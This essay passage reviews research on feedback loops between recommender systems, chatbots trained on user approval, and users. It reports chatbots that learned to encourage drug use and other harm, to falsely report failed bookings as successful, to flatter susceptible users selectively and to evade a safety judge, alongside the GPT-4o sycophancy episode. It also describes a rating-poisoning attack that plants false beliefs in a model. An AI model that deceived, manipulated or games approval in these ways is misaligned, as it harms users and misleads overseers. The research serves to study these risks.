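Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by driving users towards one spot on the circle, until they chose content that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender left users' tastes much closer to both safe paths, but its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Most companies would probably consider this a substantial loss, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight.

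The penalty also worked when the recommender trained only on the neural network's imitation of the users, which is closer to what a company could do. But the network's estimates were too optimistic. They gave the long-horizon recommender without a penalty a score of 2.05 under natural tastes, when the true score was −1.09. The estimates still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but a company relying on them would have thought this recommender was fairly harmless.

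The choice of safe shifts is debatable too. A random recommender is not neutral if most of the catalogue is football, and the penalty would also discourage changes the user welcomes, such as learning to enjoy opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and will penalise some harmless systems. The larger uncertainty is whether real tastes change in anything like the way they do in the simulation.

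### What likes teach people

There is better evidence that social media reinforces posting by real people. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated posting like a rat's lever-pressing, with likes in place of food, and predicted that people would post sooner when likes had been coming in faster.

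The prediction follows from two costs. Posts in quick succession take effort, but waiting delays the next batch of likes. In a simple version, the effort costs C/τ, where τ is the time between posts, and the wait costs R × τ, where R is the average rate of likes. The total is lowest when

τ = √(C/R)

If C is 4, the best gap is two days when R is 1 like a day and one day when R is 4. In the researchers' own model, the person also learns, adjusting their estimate of R and their readiness to post after each new batch of likes.

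On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the estimated rate of likes was high than when it was low. The difference was 8% on the men's fashion forum, 16% on the women's and 18% on the gardening forum. For about 70% of Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. One group of users hardly responded to likes, and people with many followers seemed to find each like less rewarding.

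Likes and posting might both increase for some other reason, such as a holiday that supplies good photographs. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wished during a 25-minute session. The researchers gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce. This shows that likes can change how often people post, but not that the habit escalates, since a person can settle at a faster pace and stay there.

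Likes also appear to affect what people say. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) covers 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, along with two experiments involving 240 people in total. Users who got positive feedback for expressing outrage became more likely to express it again. The British Psychological Society's summary, *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, says that people with politically moderate networks were particularly sensitive to likes and shares. It adds that people may also express outrage because their friends do. That could spread anger through a network without any reward, as reciprocity can.

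*Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarisation, describes the neural mechanism connecting such findings to reward as hypothetical, and Lindström's behavioural data do not test it. Popular accounts nevertheless often explain the findings by the effect of likes on the brain.

The likes in these studies came, or seemed to come, from other people. The platform decides how many people see a post, and therefore how many could like it. If its ranking favours angry posts, it can increase the reward for writing them even though the platform gives no likes itself. The studies provide fairly strong evidence that people learned from likes, but they don't show whether the ranking changed in response to what people had learned.

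### Users who train their feeds on purpose

People also try to influence what a feed learns about them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. In two five-minute sessions, each person listened to songs and could like, dislike or skip them.

The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group was told neither. The songs came up at random regardless of what participants did, so any difference between the groups had to come from participants'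 beliefs about the algorithm.

People who believed likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed listening time mattered. Participants who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. They also skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song, as if they were hurrying to give the algorithm more information. One participant disliked a song by Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands.

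Some expected differences did not appear. Average listening time did not differ significantly between people given different information about the algorithm, and that information did not matter more to people who expected recommendations. Younger participants were not consistently more strategic than older ones. Cen and colleagues also asked people about their behaviour on real platforms and estimated that 47% deliberately steered their recommendations, but they used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and its totals varied a lot between runs.

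This is planning more than reinforcement, because the participants changed their behaviour in response to a sentence in the instructions, before any recommendation could have rewarded them. On a real platform, better recommendations might then reinforce the habit, but the random songs in this study could not.

Users can slow a loop by steering it deliberately. Some participants said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they did not want a feed full of similar ones. Similarly, if Maria stops replying to posts about taxes because she knows that replying brings her more of them, the habit is less likely to grow. Steering also makes engagement harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues point out that clicks could rise after a change because people dislike the new recommendations and are trying to correct them. A company that mistook those clicks for approval would keep the change.

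### What the ranking adds to people's own choices

An angry feed may reflect the accounts a user follows rather than the platform's ranking. To separate these two influences, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set held the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown the user, and the other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed together.

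Tweets that Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger than tweets in the chronological set (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side (0.17). People wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18), although they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (0.06). Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

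Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what users say they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer.

Other audits disagree about whether ranking favours what users already believe. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, found that for 51 far-left participants the system amplified tweets from far-left accounts they followed by about 22%. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 43%. Epstein and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and compared their stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values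 in their feeds. The accounts they followed matched their values moderately well (a correlation of 0.30), but the posts the ranking promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15). The conflict was clear among Democrats (−0.23) and very small among Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republicans' figure was slightly positive. The two audits used different measures at different times, so both could be right.

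Automated accounts can help isolate a platform's influence because their habits stay fixed. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes Twitter accounts that had no political preferences and started by following different news sources. Those that started with right-leaning sources stayed in conservative surroundings, while those that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre and began sharing more conservative content. An account that drifts this way looks like a person whose opinions are changing, although it has no opinions and learns nothing from rewards. A change in what a user shares is therefore weak evidence that the feed has reinforced anything in that user.

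The push may also be weaker than many people assume. Milli and colleagues note that early fears that YouTube's recommendations led people to extreme videos gave way to evidence that viewers often reach them through subscriptions and links from other sites. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review, concludes that online echo chambers may matter less than commonly assumed and are smaller than offline ones. It also cites an experiment with US Twitter users in which seeing posts by opinion leaders from the opposing party made people more polarised. A feed that showed users only views they agreed with might therefore not be the most polarising one.

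### Experiments on real feeds

An audit can show what a ranking selects, but measuring how the selection affects people requires an experiment. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a week-long experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. Their browser extension used a language model to identify political posts that combined several kinds of hostility or antidemocratic sentiment. It moved these posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

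People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that American attitudes took about three years to move that far. Anger changed by about five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the later survey showed no significant effect on emotions. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

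The loop also requires people to reward hostile posts with more engagement, but there was no clear evidence that they did. People shown extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in their control group, and liked 5.46%, against 4.48%. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46%, against 0.74% in their control group, and liked 4.15%, against 4.96%. All four differences are consistent with a self-reinforcing loop, but chance could explain each of them. Time on the site did not change significantly either. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Engagement from these users would therefore have rewarded a learning system for showing more politics, but not clearly for favoring hostile posts.

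In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to either X's own algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged with X (by 0.14 standard deviations) and moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events (by 0.12). For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

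Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though about three times as many people were in that part of the experiment. Their political attitudes stayed the same, and their engagement fell by an amount that could be due to chance. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties or which party people identified with. This is evidence against a simple account in which the algorithm steadily makes people more hostile, although an effect from before the study began might not reverse in seven weeks.

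Gauthier and colleagues recount that Guess and colleagues had found something similar on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments on YouTube, one on gun policy and two on the minimum wage, that compared slanted recommendations with balanced ones.

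Short experiments might miss a slow change in attitudes. But the experiments that found an effect were short too, and nobody knows whether the two-degree shift on X would have grown, stayed the same or faded over a year. Together, the experiments show that ranking can influence people in some circumstances, but they give little support to the idea that it usually makes them more polarised.

### Have creators changed their tone?

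A feed might also affect the people who write for it. Cen and colleagues cite research on creators who adjust what they post, and how often, to suit recommender systems. The work on outrage suggests that ordinary users change their tone in response to likes. If a ranking also gives hostile posts a larger audience, politicians and professional creators would have an obvious reason to write more of them.

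Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that political posts about the other side tended to attract more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, which is evidence of the reward. The finding was a correlation, and they could not tell how much the platforms' ranking contributed to it or who was engaging. It also does not show that the engagement made any politician or party more hostile, because someone who had always written attacks would get the same extra engagement.

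The overall tone could worsen without any creator changing, if the ranking favours hostile posts and milder creators get discouraged and leave. Evidence that creators change their own tone would therefore have to come from the same creators before and after a change in ranking. It would be stronger if the shift were largest among those whose hostile posts had gained the most from the new ranking.

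Such a change would also distort the audits. Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed to represent Twitter without the ranking. If creators had already learned to write angrier posts for the ranked feed, the chronological feed would contain those posts too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's influence.

### Does any study follow both sides?

None of these studies with real people followed both a platform's updates and changes in the same users over time. Piccardi and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing engagement loop as a major hypothesis about polarisation, but their extension did not learn from the participants. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* combines an audit with a survey that asked 1,008 users how their feeds had changed over the previous year. Users' memories cannot establish whether the feed's ranking changed or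 the users had become quicker to notice certain videos.

Epstein and colleagues propose the most specific mechanism. They suggest that Democrats on X reply to posts that conflict with their values, the system responds by showing them more such posts, and they then reply even more. Their data fit the first step, since Democrats' replies went to posts slightly at odds with their values while their likes and reposts did not. However, replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, and the usable engagement data came from just 149 people over a single day. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

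Even a confirmed "flywheel" might not be mutual reinforcement. Suppose Maria replies to 3% of the infuriating posts she sees. If the system starts showing her 50 of them a day instead of 10, her replies rise from 0.3 a day to 1.5, although she is no more inclined to reply to any given post. The system has learned from her replies, but she is only answering hostility with hostility and has not learned to reply more readily. This is not a coercive cycle either, because her replies bring more provocation instead of relief. The reinforcement would be mutual only if something about replying, such as likes from her own side, made her reply to a growing share of the posts.

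Gauthier and colleagues came closest to observing both sides. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. The researchers found that in a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher for these people than for those who had never switched. The algorithm had influenced whom people followed, and those follows changed what they would see even without it. This could explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect, but the researchers did not switch the same people on and then off again, and the people who had chosen each feed might differ in other ways.

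A chronological feed can produce this result without learning, since it shows posts from the accounts a person follows. The experiment did not show whether X's ranking also learned from the new follows, promoted more activists because of them, and led the same people to follow still more. It compared people only before and after seven weeks, so it cannot distinguish a habit that is still growing from one that changed in the first few days and then stopped changing.

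## What chatbots learn from user approval

Training a chatbot on user approval can push it towards whatever people like to hear, because it writes its own replies, while a social media feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. Companies still have good reasons to train this way. User ratings are free, while paid raters are expensive, and the ratings may help a developer adapt a chatbot to each person's tastes.

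User ratings are risky feedback to train on because they are gameable. A system can raise them by deceiving or influencing people instead of serving them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far a chatbot would go in manipulating and deceiving users if training rewarded it for their approval. Their experiments cover how people's rewards shape the agent, which is one half of mutual reinforcement, in more detail than any of the work on feeds.

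### Four simulated settings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In most of the experiments, other copies of the model played the users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely, and used the updated chatbot in the next round.

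In the therapy setting, users felt tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to reserve a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking system always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky. Those who did it had a good experience and could give higher ratings afterwards. In the politics setting, users asked leading questions and liked it when the chatbot agreed with them.

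| Setting | Average rating before training | After training | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.3 | 8.6 | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking | 2.9 | 8.3 | Report failed bookings as successful, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | 8.4 | 9.5 | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | 6.8 | 9.6 | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

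Some of the replies were dangerous. A chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the chatbot called a small hit "a great idea". It also told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an essential medicine would not make much difference.

In the advice setting, the chatbot had a small incentive to influence the user. It could earn higher ratings later in the conversation by changing what the user did in the meantime, and it learned to do so. These conversations had only two turns. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten turns, the training became unstable and the chatbot did not become much more harmful.

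Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The simulated users learned nothing between rounds, since the instructions behind their ratings stayed the same. A chatbot can therefore become more extreme without mutual reinforcement, because it is still learning what a fixed audience rewards. If a real chatbot became more flattering with each version, that alone would not show that its users had changed.

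The booking setting resembles half of a coercive cycle. Users pressured the chatbot with low ratings, and it learned to yield by giving them false good news. In the other half, users would complain more often because complaining had worked, but these users could not learn to do that.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people probably would not approve of a therapy chatbot that encouraged them to steal, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, in which as few as 2% rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot's input included a short profile of each user, like the notes that a commercial assistant stores in its memory. It learned to behave harmfully with the susceptible users and normally with everyone else.

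Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. Both versions send the same message asking for help. When the profile describes Mateo as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the chatbot offers to help him do that. When it describes him as believing the chatbot's advice is infallible, the chatbot tells him to yell more often and says his wife should be more submissive.

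The ratings show why training favours this selective approach. The table gives the average rating from each type of user, and the last column is my combination of the two for a population with 2% susceptible users.

| Chatbot | Susceptible users | Other users | Average with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only on susceptible users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
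| Trained on the mixture | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

A chatbot that encouraged everyone's worst habits would be very unpopular with this audience. The selective chatbot gets a higher average rating than both alternatives. But the higher ratings from susceptible users add only 0.02 × (6.50 − 4.30) = 0.044 points to the overall average, so a company watching that average would hardly notice them. Training can still pick up the pattern because it uses individual conversations, and the profiles distinguish the ones that are different.

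The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were susceptible and the researchers changed the clues that identified them. When the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target them even faster. In two harder versions, it had to rely on subtle differences in wording or on how the user replied during the conversation. In these versions, it behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others, so some users who wanted good advice got harmful advice by mistake.

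### Adding safety data and a judge

Developers would normally try to counteract this kind of learning. Williams and colleagues first mixed in standard examples of safe and unsafe answers, which made up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the chatbot's scores on general safety tests.

The researchers then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this judge, including one with a written set of principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. The judges often helped, but none worked well in every setting.

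In the booking setting, a judge stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, so the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking system failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. Such advice sounds considerate, and the judge often let it through, even though the researchers had told the judge that hiding an error counted as deception.

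In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce similar ones, apparently by generalising from borderline replies that the judge considered acceptable. If mild encouragement gets a higher rating than neutral advice, training can make the chatbot more encouraging than any example it was trained on.

### How realistic are the users?

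Williams and colleagues acknowledge that real booking systems do not always fail and that risky decisions do not always feel good afterwards. Their experiments cannot show how often a commercial chatbot would learn such habits. The chatbot and most of its users were also the same kind of model, which may have made the users unusually easy to exploit. The effect appeared in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but all three are small by the standards of late 2026.

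The researchers reply that the simulation needs to resemble only a small minority of real users, because the chatbot can identify them. I think this is a good answer to the complaint that most people are more sensible than the simulated users. It is less convincing if the susceptible minority gives few ratings or is hard to recognise. Real people also react less consistently than a model following instructions.

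In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot partly to maximise the predicted chance that a user would respond with a "Love Reaction". In a live test, they randomly assigned users to an ordinary version, a moderately optimised one or an aggressively optimised one, and each version received at least a million prompts. The more weight training had given to the prediction, the more Love Reactions the chatbot received.

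The aggressive version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. Perhaps people often left a heart on a warm goodbye, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, though this is only a guess. The result suggests that training on approval will not always keep people talking. The signal a company chooses also matters. Training on time spent would presumably have discouraged early goodbyes but might have encouraged other bad habits. The test compared three versions at one stage of development, so it does not show how the chatbot and its users would have changed over repeated rounds.

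### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 is a clearer example of approval going wrong in a widely used product. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

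The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was one of several changes in the update, which also altered the use of memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

A company can make a chatbot favor flattery by giving user approval more weight, even if users' tastes stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest reply has the higher total (0.77 to 0.72) if approval counts for 10%, but the flattering reply does (0.76 to 0.71) if approval counts for 30%.

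Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the update with a version that left out only the user ratings, so it is hard to know how much the ratings contributed. The episode is even weaker evidence of how the model influenced users, because they had it for only a few days and OpenAI did not report whether their habits changed. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, after the launch, so feedback may have helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it.

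OpenAI still planned to use user feedback. In its first account, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users influence their own conversations with real-time feedback. Focusing on long-term satisfaction may discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but as Bob's case showed, it can also reward a system for changing what satisfies people.

Developers also have other ways to train a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study led by an Anthropic researcher, says that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, though human feedback still plays a central role. Developers now often use artificial examples based on a written description of how the model should behave. The study warns that user ratings could create bad incentives if developers train on them, but it doesn't say whether Anthropic does so with Claude.

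### What Claude's users approve of

The same study offers the best evidence of what real users reward. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a single transcript rarely shows whether harm followed.

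Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts the rate at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In severe cases involving beliefs, Claude might agree that a user's family and colleagues were part of a conspiracy. In those involving actions, it might write message after message for a user to send to a romantic partner. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

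The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training Claude directly on these ratings might therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

The pattern partly reversed when users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that a user had made a judgement or taken an action against their values. But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave above-average ratings. Some of them ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

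The drop in ratings is less informative than it may seem, because researchers often identified a harmful action by the user's regret, in remarks such as "it wasn't me". People who say they regret taking advice will tend to rate the conversation badly. People who regretted it but never came back to say so would not appear in this group. Their earlier thumbs-up could still count as approval because, as with the supermarket tantrum, the reward comes before the harm.

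These comparisons also have no experimental control. People who ask Claude to take their side may give higher ratings whatever it says. Sharma and colleagues did not show the same person a more careful reply for comparison, and each rating covered a whole conversation. The ratings show that users did not generally dislike these conversations, but not that they approved because of the harmful features.

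The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the period, especially from about June 2025. An escalating loop could cause this, but so could a change in who gives ratings. As models improve, people may complain less about basic errors, which would leave a larger share of emotional conversations among those rated. The rise also appeared within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift in subjects cannot explain all of it. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, the rise did not come simply from Claude learning to flatter people more.

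### Does the reward model pass approval on?

The preference model (also called a reward model) that scores a chatbot's answers during training may pass on users' taste for harmful agreement or filter it out. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, for example by asking the chatbot to settle a moral question for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 answers to each prompt. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which selects the answer that the preference model scores highest out of N. A larger N gives the preference model more influence over the result.

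Suppose 40% of the answers to a prompt are disempowering and N is 4. If a preference model's scores are unrelated to disempowerment, it will pick a disempowering answer 40% of the time. If it always ranks disempowering answers last, it will pick one only when all four are disempowering, which happens 0.4⁴ ≈ 3% of the time. If it always ranks them first, it will pick one whenever at least one of the four is disempowering, which happens 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% of the time.

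With Anthropic's preference model, much as with the indifferent one, the share of disempowering answers did not change substantially as N rose. This is somewhat reassuring, because the thumbs-up data had suggested that people's immediate approval would increase the share. But an indifferent preference model will not correct a chatbot that already gives such answers. The prompts were also artificial, and the model that classified the answers sometimes gave near-identical ones different labels.

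### How a few users can steer a model

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one person's ratings can matter even in a system with millions of users. In their attack, an ordinary user asks a chatbot to flip a coin and give one of two answers depending on the result. For example, one answer describes an invented African animal called a wag, and the other says that no such species exists. The user gives a thumbs-up whenever the false answer appears, and the developer later trains on the ratings.

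The researchers simulated this with 2,000 ratings, 10% of them from the attacker. Before training, a small open model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice tests. After training, it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a Wag?" in the prompt. Its general knowledge scores barely changed.

The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. In an experiment with fake financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% before any attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings fail to cancel the attack because ratings on other subjects, such as recipes, teach the model nothing about the stock market.

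The attack was much less effective when the model had to write its own answer. At most of the scales tested, its answers about wags and financial news reverted to what it had learned before the attack. Even when the attacker supplied half of the 10,000 ratings, only 16% of the answers contained the false claim. The exception was insecure computer code, which appeared in 60% of answers after the standard attack, perhaps because the model could already write such code and the attack only had to make it do so more often. Commercial developers may also filter out suspicious ratings, but the experiments did not test such filtering.

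These attackers steered the model deliberately, without any encouragement from it, but people might have a similar effect without planning to. If a few hundred users reward a chatbot for confirming the same conspiracy theory, and hardly anyone else discusses it, their ratings could shift the chatbot's answers about it. Neither the attack nor the experiment with susceptible users required a majority, which weakens the argument that millions of sensible users will keep a chatbot in check.

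### Learning about one person and learning from everyone

A chatbot can adapt in three ways, and only one of them changes the model itself.

| Where it adapts | What changes | Whose conversations change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | The text the model is responding to | One user's | Until the conversation ends |
| Through memory | Stored notes about a user | One user's | Until someone changes or deletes the notes |
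| Through training | The model | All users' | Until another update changes it |

Adaptation within a conversation can look like rapid learning. Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs usually became more elaborate as a conversation went on. The user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. Problems with value judgements and actions more often stayed steady. Anthropic describes users in such exchanges as creating "a feedback loop with Claude". This is a fair description of the conversation, but Claude's tendencies were the same in the next user's chat, so the exchange had not reinforced them.

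Memory can carry the effects of one conversation into the next. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. An assistant that remembers a user is vegetarian is only using stored information. If it noted that she cheered up when it agreed with her, and then agreed with her more often, that would be closer to reinforcement.

Training and memory can also work together. In the Mateo experiment, training on many users taught the chatbot to flatter people whose profiles suggested they would reward it. Mateo's profile then determined whether the chatbot treated him as one of them. Its flattery could therefore seem to come from a long relationship with him, even if it had learned the behaviour from other people's ratings before he sent his first message.

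## What users learn from chatbots that please or press them

When a chatbot learns to flatter Mateo, the reinforcement is mutual only if the flattery also changes him, for example by bringing him back more often or making him quicker to reward agreement. The simulated users in those experiments could not learn, so evidence of this effect has to come from real people.

### Advice that takes the user's side

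Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when a chatbot takes someone's side in a quarrel. To measure how often this happens, they first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

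The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either defended or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those with a sycophantic adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

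People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic adviser. In the live experiment they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward sycophancy, and if the users did return, the sycophancy would have reinforced asking the chatbot for advice. But Cheng and colleagues measured only what people said they would do after one conversation. For the cycle to escalate, people would also have to reward flattery more strongly the second or third time, which the experiments did not test.

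It is also unclear how much of the difference came from flattery. Suppose people start at 5 on the seven-point scale. The two groups end up one point apart if praise raises one group to 6 and criticism has no effect, or if praise has no effect and criticism lowers the other group to 4. A neutral adviser would help distinguish these cases, but Cheng and colleagues did not include one because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

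*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* had a better comparison group. Its participants talked to an AI system that tried to strengthen or weaken their political views, or discussed something else. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. Criticism may therefore account for much of the effect in the quarrel experiments. But people may be easier to flatter about a quarrel with a flatmate than about housing policy.

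Knowing that the adviser is a machine doesn't seem to protect people from the influence of sycophancy. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but the sycophantic reply influenced them just as much. It had more influence on those who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "fair" or "honest".

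Flattery is also easy to miss. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and hidden commercial motives, but they often accepted flattery as normal chatbot behaviour. A few preferred the manipulative replies because they found them comforting or entertaining. The sample is small, but the findings fit Skinner's view that people overlook control by approval more easily than control by unpleasant means.

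A chatbot can also change people's judgement without praising them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Glickman and Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. The answers leaned slightly towards sad. An algorithm trained on them leaned further towards sad, and new participants who saw its answers became more biased themselves. However, the algorithm learned only from the original participants and influenced only the new ones. The new participants may also have moved towards its answers because they thought it was accurate, which would be persuasion rather than reinforcement.

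### A month with a friendlier chatbot

If flattery reinforces users' habit of returning to a chatbot, its effects should appear over weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, and added or subtracted different amounts of it. At +1 the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The researchers assigned people to these versions at random, so differences between the groups should come from the chatbot rather than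 from the kind of person who seeks out a friendly one.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. The pleasant behaviour became less pleasant with repetition, which is the opposite of what a simple account of mutual pleasing would predict.

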